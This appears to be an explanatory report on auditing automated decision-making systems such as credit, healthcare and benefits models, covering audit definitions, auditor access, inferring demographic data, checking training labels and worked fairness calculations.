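# Auditing automated decision-making systems: data review, model evaluation and production monitoring

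## Automated decisions, audits and the three methods

An automated decision-making system consists of software that makes decisions about people, or influences those decisions with a score or recommendation, and the rules and staff around that software. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers to pick candidates for interview, and public agencies to grant benefits or choose which claims to investigate. An auditor checks whether a system meets a standard set in advance. The auditor can review the system's training data and the data it receives, evaluate how its model behaves on test cases, and monitor the decisions it produces once it is in use.

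### One decision, from application to outcome

A hypothetical lender receives a loan application. The applicant states her income, job and debts, and the lender adds her credit bureau record. A model, the part of the system that turns a person's data into a score or prediction, returns 0.88, meaning an estimated 88% chance that she will repay.

The lender bought the system from a vendor, the organisation that built it. The vendor fitted the model to training data, in this case several years of old loans. The model's target, which is what it is built to predict, is repayment. Each old loan has a label recording whether it was repaid. Sometimes nobody can record what matters, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of medical need. Other systems apply rules that people wrote instead of learning from data. *Experiences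 on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, in INTOSAI Journal, explains that the Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch national audit office, designed its 2021 audit framework for both kinds of system.

The lender needs a threshold, the score at which the decision changes, to turn a score of 0.88 into a decision. The lender is the deployer here, the organisation that uses the system to decide. Suppose the system approves everyone at 0.90 or above, refuses everyone below 0.85, and sends the cases in between to a loan officer. The officer opens this applicant's file, notices that she paid off one of the listed debts last month, and approves the loan. Two years later she has repaid it, and the lender has one more label. If the officer had refused her, the lender would never have learned whether she would have repaid. Specialists call this gap in the evidence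 selective labels.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an audit guide from the US Government Accountability Office, has three terms for the officer's role, taken from a Singaporean framework. A human is "in the loop" when the system only recommends and a person makes the final decision, "on the loop" when the system acts while a person watches and can take over, and "out of the loop" when the system acts and nobody can override it. The invented lender combines two of these arrangements, since officers decide the middle band and the software alone decides the rest. An auditor who looked only at the scores would miss the officers' work. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes an audit that also examined human judgement. The auditors compared social workers' own risk scores with those of a decision-support algorithm to see when the workers adjusted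 their judgement and when they kept it.

An auditor can learn little from one file about how the lender treats people in general, and needs the totals for a year. The lender offers two products, X and Y, and receives 10,000 applications from two groups, A and B. These might be men and women, or any other protected groups. Members of a protected group share a characteristic, such as sex or race, and the law restricts discrimination based on it.

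| Product | Group | Applications | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 |
| X | B | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Y | A | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Y | B | 1,000 | 720 | 280 |
| Both | A | 8,000 | 4,800 | 3,200 |
| Both | B | 2,000 | 1,020 | 980 |

A group's selection rate is the share of the group that receives the favourable decision. If a lender approves 50 of 200 applicants from a group, the group's selection rate is 25%. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

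### What makes an examination an audit

Researchers disagree about what "audit" means. The book *Auditing AI*, by a group of scholars called the Marquand House Collective, defines it broadly as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*). Danaé Metaxa, one of the book's authors, gave a narrower definition in an interview, describing auditing as a way to learn how a system works "without direct access to the internals" (Scheffler, 2026, *Opening AI's black box*). That definition covers a researcher who sends the lender made-up applications, but not an inspector who reads the vendor's code.

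The disagreement probably comes from the word's history. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces it through three traditions. Modern financial auditing began with a British law of 1844 that required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety auditors check whether a business does what its own policies and the law require. Since the 1950s, social scientists have run field experiments called "audit studies", in which they randomly vary a characteristic such as race and observe how people respond. Metaxa's definition resembles the social scientists' use, and GAO's guide grew out of government auditing, where the auditor expects to see the files. Mökander defines an audit as a structured process for checking an organisation's past or present behaviour against predefined standards, regulations or norms, which is wide enough to cover both. This wider sense is the useful one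 here because data review is hardly possible without files.

A vendor's data scientists also test their model, often with the same statistics that an auditor would use. An audit differs mostly in who does the work and what rules they must follow. Davis and colleagues take three conditions for an audit from aerospace, where audits of how a system's parts work together date from the 1960s. The auditors must be independent and external, and they must follow a traceable process under a standard or certification scheme. They must also test at the level where the fault could occur, so a requirement on the whole system needs a test of the whole system. A vendor that tests its model's accuracy on old loans, using a metric it chose itself, fails the first condition and very likely the third, because a test of the model alone can't show what loan officers do with a score of 0.88.

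Much published work on AI audits falls short of these conditions too. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that dealt with audits of how AI systems fit together and into their surroundings. Fewer than half of the 58 used the word "auditor", usually without stating the auditor's position or qualifications. The system's own developers took part in 46.6%. One team set out to audit systems that classify melanomas but measured only the model. These figures describe the literature more than how audits are done in practice, because about two thirds of the documents propose an audit method rather than apply an existing one.

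Some writers prefer to reserve "audit" for a stricter sense. Diakopoulos suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" is a better name when a product team checks its own product. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) instead uses "assurance" to mean a continuing and possibly voluntary review by outsiders of both the technology and the organisation's processes. A company's statement that its system has passed an "audit" or an "assurance review" therefore means little unless readers know who did the work and what standard they used.

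### Who performs audits

Internal auditors work for the vendor or the deployer but outside the team that built the system. They have access to the code, the data and the people, and can start before launch. Diakopoulos holds that how much their work contributes to accountability depends on their unit's power and independence. For US government agencies, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) calls internal audit "necessary but not sufficient" and proposes also involving the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the inspectors general, the watchdogs attached to individual agencies.

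A contracted auditor is an outside firm or research group that the audited organisation invites and usually pays. Davis and colleagues note a related term, "collaborative auditor", for an outsider who works with the organisation to get information and access. However, a client who dislikes strict findings can hire a different auditor the next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for companies that build the most advanced AI models, would require auditors and companies to disclose their financial ties, standardise the terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and impose waiting periods on people who move between the industry and its auditors. A bank that hires a firm to examine its credit model could adopt all of these safeguards too.

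Independent auditors choose their own subject and answer to someone other than the organisation they examine. Some are public bodies, such as the Netherlands Court of Audit, whose 2022 audit examined nine algorithms that the Dutch government used. The *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* from Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, cites that audit as a model. Other independent auditors are academics, journalists or campaign groups, who usually work uninvited and with only what they can see from outside. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) collects research on their position. Developers decide who gets access to a model and in what form, and researchers who probe one without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats.

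More independent auditors tend to have less access. Public audit offices have legal powers that partly solve this problem. But when twelve European audit offices examined their governments' readiness for AI between 2024 and 2025, some could not get answers to every question, according to *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a joint report from EUROSAI, the European association of such offices.

### Three methods and two objectives

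Data review examines the data used to build the model and the data it receives in use, to check whether they describe the right people and the right outcome accurately enough for the purpose. At the invented lender, a reviewer would check whether the old loans include enough people like today's applicants. The reviewer would also check how long a repaid debt stays in the credit record, because the applicant with the score of 0.88 nearly lost her loan to an error of that kind.

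Model evaluation tests how well the model predicts, and for whom, by measuring its accuracy and behaviour on past or constructed cases. The evaluator can run old loans through the model and compare its scores with whether the borrowers repaid, or invent two applicants who differ in one detail and check whether their scores differ. The evaluator can do both before the lender uses the model to decide real applications.

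Production monitoring is the repeated measurement of a system's inputs, outputs and results while it makes real decisions, starting at launch. It shows how the system is affecting applicants now and whether that has changed. Applicants, the economy and the habits of loan officers all change, so a good test result from before launch can go out of date through drift, a change over time in the inputs or in how they relate to outcomes.

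An auditor may use each method to assess reliability, fairness or both. A system is reliable if it does its intended job correctly and consistently, across the range of cases it handles and over time. A model that ranks borrowers well in March and badly in November is unreliable, and so is a system that drops the income field from one application in ten. GAO also calls data reliable if they fit the purpose of the audit and are sufficiently complete and accurate.

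Fairness is harder to define. As an audit objective, it means that the system's decisions and errors do not disadvantage a protected group in ways the chosen standard does not allow. GAO advises testing accuracy separately for each demographic group, since a model that is accurate overall may make most of its mistakes about one of them. Someone must still decide which disadvantages count and how large they must be. One participant in the expert forum behind GAO's guide proposed judging a system against the organisation's own definition of bias, which is practical but lets the audited organisation choose the standard it is judged by. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues instead that auditors should be able to set the measures and criteria themselves. Discrimination law settles part of the question where it applies. For the rest, reporting that a system is "fair" tells readers almost nothing unless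 the auditor names the measure used.

The two objectives can also come apart. A system that makes the same unjustified distinction every day is perfectly consistent.

### GAO's framework of 2021

In June 2021, GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, published its guide, an early official statement of how to divide this work. The guide has 31 "key practices" under four principles. It drew on an earlier joint paper by the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, which includes a catalogue of audit questions for machine learning. The German office, the Bundesrechnungshof, presents the joint paper in its *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*.

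| Principle | Key practices | A question to ask | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | What does the organisation expect the system to achieve? | Strategic and implementation plans |
| Data | 8 | How well do the data represent the people the system serves? | Records of where the data came from, samples of training data |
| Performance | 9 | Does the system perform differently for different demographic groups? | Performance results, descriptions of steps taken against bias |
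| Monitoring | 5 | Has the organisation set an acceptable range of drift? | Monitoring plans, documents showing how it chose the range |

The last three principles correspond closely, though not exactly, to data review, model evaluation and production monitoring. GAO puts the data that flow into a working system under data, and human supervision under performance. Governance covers who in the organisation is responsible for the system, what risks managers considered and what they wrote down. Mökander would call an audit of these matters process-oriented rather than technology-oriented. Governance directly affects whether the other work can be done at all, so GAO tells agencies that buy a system to secure access to its data, models and parameters in the contract with the vendor.

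GAO pairs the questions for every practice with procedures that follow a fixed order of collecting, reviewing and interviewing. To assess the reliability of training data, the auditor first collects the organisation's own reliability assessment, records of the data's origin and a sample of the data. The auditor then checks whether the sample is accurate, complete and representative, and runs a statistical analysis to verify the organisation's assessment. Finally, the auditor interviews data staff, lawyers, social scientists and civil liberties advocates. The order matters because GAO treats documents as a way to verify, support or challenge what people say in interviews. The auditor must judge whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient and of appropriate quality to support a finding.

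The guide sets no pass marks. The organisation decides how much drift is acceptable, and the auditor judges whether that range suits the risk. The list of practices rests on expert opinion. GAO drew it from a two-day forum with 23 experts, 34 interviews and 68 publications, and kept a practice if at least two independent sources called it important. This shows that people in the field agreed on the list, but not whether agencies that follow it make fewer mistakes.

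GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) still lists the guide among the key documents for governing the agency's own use of AI. Practice elsewhere is unbalanced. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 count in which more than 57% of the measures proposed for responsible AI applied to the model and 3% to the full system. The twelve European offices found that governments had not consistently built monitoring and evaluation into their AI projects, and that the indicators they did track often measured efficiency.

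## Records, access and demographic data an auditor needs

### Turning a claim into a criterion

Suppose the invented lender tells an auditor that its system is fair. To test that claim, the auditor needs a criterion, a statement specific enough that evidence could prove it false. The criterion must specify whose applications count (the population), when the lender decided them (the period), what the auditor calculates (the measure) and how far the result may fall short (the tolerance). For example, the criterion could be that every group's impact ratio is at least 0.80 for all applications for products X and Y that the lender decided in 2025.

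The lender approved 60% of group A and 51% of group B, so B's impact ratio is 0.51 / 0.60 = 0.85 and the lender passes. If the criterion covered product X alone, the rates would be 40% and 30%, the ratio would be 0.75, and the lender would fail. Choosing the population after seeing the results would therefore let someone choose the verdict, so the auditor should write the criterion down first. In an experiment with US census survey data, Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, likewise set a criterion before the analysis, which was to count a change in a gap between groups only if it reached one percentage point.

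The criterion should also state whether the auditor presumes compliance or the audited company has to prove it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting hypothesis works like a legal presumption and the other side has the burden of proof. With 10,000 applications, the 95% confidence interval for the lender's ratio, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, is 0.81 to 0.89. With 1,000 applications and the same approval rates, it would be 0.73 to 0.98. The smaller lender would pass if the auditor presumes compliance and fail if the lender has to prove it.

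Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, say the auditor and the organisation should agree beforehand on the standards, the evidence to collect, the tests to run and the staff to interview. They also warn that an audit that uses the developers' own definition of quality can't find what the developers overlooked. The auditor can add other tests, though this makes the result harder to compare with other audits.

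### The records behind one decision

To check a criterion against past decisions, the auditor has to be able to reconstruct them. For the applicant who scored 0.88, a complete log would look like this:

| Record | Entry | What nobody can test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Income, job, debts, including one she had already paid off | Whether the system worked from wrong data |
| Model version | Release 4.2 | Whether an update changed people's scores |
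| Score | 0.88 | Whether a gap between groups comes from the model or the staff |
| Thresholds in force | Approve at 0.90, refuse below 0.85 | Whether the lender applied one rule to everyone |
| Staff action | Officer approved the loan | How often officers approve the middle band, and for whom |
| Reason | Debt paid last month | Whether officers accept the same reason from every applicant |
| Outcome | Repaid after two years | Whether the scores predicted repayment |

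The auditor can take a sample of logged decisions, run the stored inputs through the stored version of the model, and compare the new scores with the logged ones. If the log has 0.88 and the rerun gives 0.93, the lender has probably kept the wrong inputs or the wrong version. The inputs need to be stored as received because credit bureaus correct their files. If the lender keeps only the latest copy, the paid-off debt will be gone when the auditor arrives. The rerun would then give a higher score and hide the error that nearly led the lender to refuse the applicant's loan.

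A log can leave people out even if every entry in it is accurate. The auditor should compare the number of entries with a count from another source, such as the online application form or the letters the lender sent. If the form received 10,400 applications and the log has 10,000, the missing 400 applicants may have given up, or a filter may have rejected them before the model scored them.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, make the general case for such records. They borrow from English administrative law, where courts review a decision as a process that starts before the decision and continues into its effects. In their view, problems often begin outside the model, for instance in what an organisation uses it for, and explaining how the model works won't reveal them. They distinguish deliberate secrecy from "unwitting opacity", where staff never thought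 to record something that a reviewer would later need. More records don't always help, since an organisation can also overwhelm a reviewer with irrelevant documents.

A system that outsiders can examine in this way is usually called auditable. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) write in *Can AI be Auditable?* that auditability includes the availability and traceability of the data, decisions and processes that an audit needs. They report that developers, who often work on several projects at once, tend to see documentation as slow and optional. Gaps in documentation are hard to fix afterwards, because an auditor cannot recover a loan officer's reason for a decision if the officer never recorded it.

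### What each level of access allows

With query access, also called black-box access, the auditor submits inputs and sees only the outputs. This is enough to compare groups' average scores on old applications or to test pairs of invented ones. The vendor doesn't have to reveal how the model works, and the auditor can use the same test on a competitor's model. Cen and Alur therefore consider query access the minimum for a meaningful audit, and access to the entire development process often unnecessary. They argue that training data can't replace query access because models built from the same data can differ in accuracy and fairness.

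Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's outputs. An auditor can try only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so the findings depend heavily on which ones the auditor thinks of. A vendor who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. When a test does fail, the auditor can learn little about the cause from the outputs. An auditor who can see the model's parameters and internal calculations can search for failures systematically and trace them to a component.

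Much of their evidence comes from large language and image models, but a credit model with twenty inputs is much easier to explore from outside. Their argument for "outside-the-box" access (code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results) applies better to credit models. With access to the old loans, an auditor can check who is in them and how the vendor defined repayment, which querying the model would not reveal. However, it is difficult to confirm that the vendor has handed over everything. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) explains that an auditor can test whether a particular item was in the training data, but has to know which items to ask about.

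Documents and staff can help answer other questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists approval emails, request tickets and escalation threads as evidence, along with interviews about how processes work in practice. At the lender, emails might show why managers chose 0.90 as the threshold, and officers might admit that on busy days they approve the whole middle band without reading the cases. The auditor still has to check this evidence. Benbouzid and colleagues distinguish information the organisation discloses, which the auditor must take on trust, from experiments the auditor runs, which can confirm or contradict it.

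Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much extra access helps an auditor. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, each with a known gap between two groups, and then trained a second model to act as the auditor and estimate the gap from 4 to 100 queries. With all but the smallest auditing models, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, since the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs.

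The result was very different in their second experiment, where the developer sometimes cheated by returning the classifier's answer to another, similar input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at detecting the false ones, however many queries it made. Detection improved when the auditor could also see the raw score, and improved further when it could see the internal layers. Cen and Alur had written in 2024 that the results of query tests are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. The newer paper, which Cen co-wrote, shows that this holds only if the answers are genuine. The classifiers were tiny, with five inputs each, so the exact figures won't transfer to a bank's model, but the weakness doesn't depend on size. An easy partial remedy is to submit inputs from real past decisions and compare the answers with the letters that applicants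 received at the time.

Vendors have serious reasons to resist giving auditors access, because their code and training methods are trade secrets and their training data may contain thousands of people's financial or medical records. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders have used query access alone to copy models and extract training data. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

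One proposed way to protect a vendor's secrets during an audit is to control how auditors examine the system. A vendor can let auditors run tests on its servers without copying the model, or have them work in a secure room on its premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Auditors can also sign confidentiality contracts, as financial auditors already do. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) matches these protections to the sensitivity of the material, from an ordinary confidentiality agreement for procedural documents to monitored sessions in a closed environment for technical material. Auditors need privacy too, because a vendor who can watch the tests can prepare for them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current practice neglects the evaluator's privacy.

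These arrangements make secrecy a weak reason to refuse all access, though they cost money and need the vendor's consent or a legal order. A vendor can still refuse, as one did with auditors in Barcelona. Auditors who get no cooperation can sometimes obtain records through the people the records describe. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, relied on the right of people in the UK and the EU to request the data a company holds about them. This method gives researchers real records, but only for people who volunteer.

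### When group membership is missing

An auditor with the full log and the model may still be unable to measure a gap between groups because nobody recorded who belongs to which group. Three common ways to get this information are to ask people, link the records to another source, or infer each person's group from other data.

Asking people for their demographic data is the most direct way to get it, but some won't answer. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 applicants for product X leave the question blank. Among those who answer, the lender approved 640 of 1,600 in group A (40%) and 240 of 800 in group B (30%), an impact ratio of 0.75. It also approved 220 of the 600 who left the question blank. If those 220 all belonged to A and the 380 rejected applicants all belonged to B, the true approval rates would be 47% for A and 20% for B. In the reverse case, they would be 32% and 45%, and A would be the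 disadvantaged group. Neither extreme is likely, but an auditor can rule them out only by making an assumption about the applicants who didn't answer. Tomar includes the number of records with unknown group among nine items that a fairness audit should disclose.

Far more than 20% of answers can be missing. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), who work at LinkedIn, report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that the company has self-reported race for about 6% of its US members. When they tried to correct statistically for who chooses to respond, their estimates got the direction of the differences right but did not reliably get the size right.

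Linking means matching applicants, usually by name, address and date of birth, to a register where they have already stated their group. Some US states, such as North Carolina, publish voter files with self-reported race. People who aren't registered, or who have moved or changed their name, drop out of the matched data, and they may well differ from those who remain in income and credit history. A UK government body has recommended having a trusted third party do the matching so that the lender never sees anyone's race.

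Where neither works, auditors in the United States often infer race from surname and address. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), multiplies two figures for each group and divides by the total over all groups:

P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) / total

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 60% to group A, and her neighbourhood is home to 0.3% of all B members and 0.1% of all A members. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.40 × 0.003 = 0.0012 for B and 0.60 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for A, so the method estimates a 0.0012 / 0.0018 = 67% chance that she belongs to B. The calculation assumes that surname and place are unrelated within a group, which is false wherever relatives live near each other.

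### How wrong labels distort a gap

Many auditors then assign each person to the most probable group. Suppose this puts 250 of the 2,000 A applicants for product X in B, and 250 of the 1,000 B applicants in A, so that the labels are right for 83% of people. If the mislabelled people are approved at the same rates as their true groups, the apparent group B contains 750 people with a 30% approval rate and 250 with a 40% rate, which makes 225 + 100 = 325 approvals.

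The errors may also follow the neighbourhood. The A members labelled B would then tend to live in poorer areas where the lender approves fewer people, say 20%, and the B members labelled A in richer areas, where it approves 40%. The number of wrong labels is the same, but the effect reverses:

| Labels | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap, percentage points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
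| True | 800 of 2,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.75 |
| Inferred, errors unrelated to approval | 775 of 2,000 | 325 of 1,000 | 6.25 | 0.84 |
| Inferred, errors follow neighbourhood | 850 of 2,000 | 250 of 1,000 | 17.5 | 0.59 |

With a tolerance of 0.80, random errors would turn a failure into a pass. The auditor can't tell from the accuracy of the labels which of the two distortions has occurred.

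Both effects appear in real data. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, inferred race for 1.85 million North Carolina voters, using first names as well, and compared it with the race the voters had reported. The two matched for 81% of voters. Of the people labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black. Of all the voters who had described themselves as Black, the method labelled only 65% as Black and 32% as White.

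They then gave each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode area. Using self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Wrong labels mix the groups, which alone would have shrunk this gap to $1.71. But when Xin and colleagues used the inferred labels directly, as an auditor would have to, the gap was $3.42, because the labelling errors were related to the premiums. The overstatement is partly due to the study's design, since both the premium and the inferred race depend on address. I expect less overstatement for decisions that depend less on where people live.

 

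Keeping the probabilities, so that the applicant above counts as two-thirds of a B member, avoids some of the damage from forced labels, but the errors are still linked to outcomes. McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, found that estimates from BISG probabilities generally understate disparities. Their correction reduced the error by up to 84% in estimates of racial differences in party registration in North Carolina. It assumes that surname has no connection with the outcome among people of the same race, place and other recorded characteristics. That is plausible for party registration, but it fails if a recruiter or a model responds to the name itself, which may be what the auditor is looking for.

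The method is often unavailable outside the United States. *ℓBISG* (2026) notes that few countries have the necessary tables of surnames by race and of each group's geographic distribution, and proposes a version that uses lists of names typical of a group.

### The conflict with privacy and discrimination law

The law often restricts the data that would reveal discrimination. US mortgage lenders must collect data on applicants' race, but lenders generally may not ask about race in applications for other credit. The ban is meant to stop them from using race in their decisions. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats racial or ethnic origin as special category data, which organisations may process only under listed exceptions. Inferring race may not avoid such rules, and it risks labelling people wrongly.

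New York City's rules for audits of hiring tools forbid inferred data, as Cen and Alur note, so candidates who haven't stated their race or sex are left out of the corresponding calculation. Auditors may also exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by the audit firm Eticas, objects that this removes groups such as Native Hawaiians, who may be among the most exposed to bias.

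LinkedIn's system is designed to measure differences between racial groups without keeping anyone's race on file. One team computes race probabilities and another holds the ranking model's scores. They encrypt both sets, match them without revealing identities, and decrypt only the totals for each group. The system then deletes the individual estimates. It also randomly changes about 5% of the self-reported answers so that nobody can be sure of any one person's. LinkedIn leaves out residents of some US states because of privacy law. In one test, recommendation quality did not differ significantly between groups, but every group scored below 80% of the figure for the full test population. Osoba and colleagues think the geographic exclusions are the most likely cause, so the finding of no difference applies only to the members included.

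## Checking what the training labels measure

Every accuracy test treats the labels as the right answers. If the labels record the wrong thing, a model can do well on all its tests and still lead to bad decisions, so an auditor who has the records should check the labels before anything else.

### From purpose to target

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, separate a model's "ideal target", which is what it should predict to serve the decision, from its "actual target", the variable it really predicts. An auditor can adapt their method to other systems in four steps:

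1. State the purpose of the decision without naming any data field. The people who use the score can say what they decide with it.
2. Write down the exact variable that the model predicts, including the period it covers.
3. Trace how each label came about: who recorded it, from what evidence, and for which people it is missing.
4. Find another measure that is closer to the purpose, and check whether people from different groups with the same score differ on it.

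The second step can be surprisingly hard. In the guide's example, the staff who use a "risk engine" know only that it predicts risk. The auditor learns from the developer's promotional material that it actually predicts next year's healthcare costs.

Definitions of repayment vary between datasets. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that Monedo, an online lender in Spain, counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which uses data from the US lending platform LendingClub, counts a loan as good if the borrower paid it off in full. A loan whose borrower falls four months behind and then repays everything is bad by the first definition and good by the second. If members of one group more often have irregular incomes, the choice of definition alone can change the gap in bad-loan rates between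 groups.

The guide recommends a table like this one for deciding which systems to examine first:

| Decision | Ideal target | Actual target | Why groups may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets extra care | Health needs | Total cost of care | Less money goes to Black patients with the same needs |
| Who sees the emergency team first | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient will probably use | Resource use varies with race and insurance |
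| Who will skip an appointment | Voluntary absence | Any absence | Some people face more obstacles to getting there |
| Who gets preventive care | New disease | A disease code on an insurance claim | Coding varies with doctors, billing and insurance |

### Health costs in place of medical need

The first row comes from the best-known case of a wrong target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment, and doctors considered enrolling those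 above the 55th.

The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest care needs, but the model predicted their total medical costs over the next year, without using race. To check whether predicted costs reflected need, the researchers counted the active chronic conditions in patients' health records and compared Black and White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8. At the same scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

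When the researchers compared costs instead, the gap almost disappeared. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, so the model predicted its target, cost, about equally well for both groups. The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

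Testing a model's accuracy on the cost label can't show that the label understates some patients' need for care. Suppose two equally ill patients each need $10,000 of care, but one gets only $8,000. A model that predicts costs of $10,000 and $8,000 makes no errors, but it ranks the patient who gets too little care lower. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have accepted cost as a reliable measure.

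Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without the health gap. They repeatedly replaced the healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. People often cite this as the effect of a better target, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, do. But the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict. The researchers tested the effect of the target itself by training three new models on the hospital's data:

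| Target | Black patients among the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, a large effect but much smaller than the one in the simulation. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health and cost cut this excess to 7,758.

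The manufacturer's choice of target had some justification, since the programme was partly meant to save money. The researchers reply that such programmes mostly prevent sudden deterioration and don't reduce costs overall. Auditors can't use statistics to decide what a programme is for, so Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and which proxies they used. The replacement measure can also understate need, because a patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses on file. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* therefore recommends checking several measures of need.

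The choice of training label may contribute to racial disparities in tax audits. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated that the US Internal Revenue Service audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency did not know taxpayers' race. In SIEPR's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, Smith connects this partly to the choice between predicting whether someone underreports income and predicting how much. Targeting large underreported amounts would direct more audits at people with high incomes, who are less likely to be Black.

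### Labels made by earlier decisions

Many labels record what an official or manager once decided. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a model at St George's Medical School in London that was trained on past admissions and learned to screen out women and racial minorities. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find benefit fraud, but its label covered any claim that contained an inaccuracy, including honest mistakes. A model trained on such a label may flag people who find the forms difficult, and tests against the same labels would count these flags as correct.

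Coston proposes a statistical check for this kind of failure. The auditor lists outcomes that the score may predict, such as a student's grades and employment after graduation, and an attribute that it must not predict, such as race. The auditor then calibrates the scores to give a probability for each one and compares the average prediction errors. The model passes only if its error for race is clearly larger than its error for every permitted outcome. In Coston's admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. A valid model can fail the test, so failure is inconclusive. Passing doesn't show that grades are a good measure of success.

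If a label depends on someone's judgement of a file, the auditor can ask other people to judge the same file. For example, an auditor could give two reviewers 200 randomly chosen past benefit claims and a written definition of fraud. The reviewers would work separately and see neither the original labels nor each other's answers.

| | Reviewer 2: fraud | Reviewer 2: no fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: fraud | 30 | 20 |
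| Reviewer 1: no fraud | 20 | 130 |

They agree on 160 of the 200 claims, or 80%. But each reviewer finds fraud in 25% of claims, so they would often agree even if they answered at random at that rate. Both would answer "fraud" in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of claims and "no fraud" in 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25%, which makes 62.5% agreement by chance. The usual correction is a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.47

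A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here the reviewers achieved less than half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. Correcting for chance matters most when fraud is rare. If each reviewer found fraud in 10 of the 200 claims and they agreed on 5 of those, they would agree on 95% of all claims, but kappa would still be 0.47. A value this low suggests that the definition of fraud is too vague, and the auditor should probably clarify it before anyone trains a model on the labels.

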